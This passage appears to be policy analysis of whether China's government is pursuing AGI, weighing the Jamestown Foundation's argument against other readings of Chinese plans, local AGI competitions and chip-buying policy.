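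### The Chinese government's many beliefs

China has no independent legislature to block a programme its leaders want, so its budget should show their priorities more clearly. But ministries, cities and state funds with their own aims also spend the money.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is following a single plan. It traces the goal of AGI to a 2017 national plan that included research on general AI models, then follows it through local programmes to national industrial policy. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme for several kinds of AGI research, including robotics and brain-inspired systems. That same month Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must seize the initiative in AI. On this account, Beijing sees wide use and frontier research as supporting each other, so its adoption targets are not evidence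 that it has given up on AGI.

The argument is a useful warning against treating adoption and AGI as opposites, but it relies heavily on inference. Jamestown treats the August 2025 AI Plus guidelines as part of the pursuit of AGI, while Transformer points out that they never mention AGI or superintelligence. The March 2026 five-year plan does say that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, but that is cautious language for a goal central to national strategy. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* also finds Chinese policymakers far more concerned with near-term use than with AGI.

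Another possible explanation for the local programmes is that officials in a poorer province may have used the word AGI to attract companies and show loyalty to Beijing, without expecting anyone to build it locally. Jamestown describes AGI competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, and winners in Anhui could receive large subsidies if they moved their projects there.

Chinese leaders could also be more interested in AGI than they admit. Webster suggests that Chinese technologists have reason to keep quiet about AGI, because the Communist Party sees it as a possible threat to its political control. Saying little about AGI is therefore weaker evidence of disbelief in China than in the United States, where companies gain from making AGI sound close.

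The Chinese government has mostly sided with planners who want customers for Chinese chipmakers, over Chinese companies that want to buy American chips to get more computing power now. It could still reverse this position if a Chinese company came close to AGI and needed American chips to reach it.
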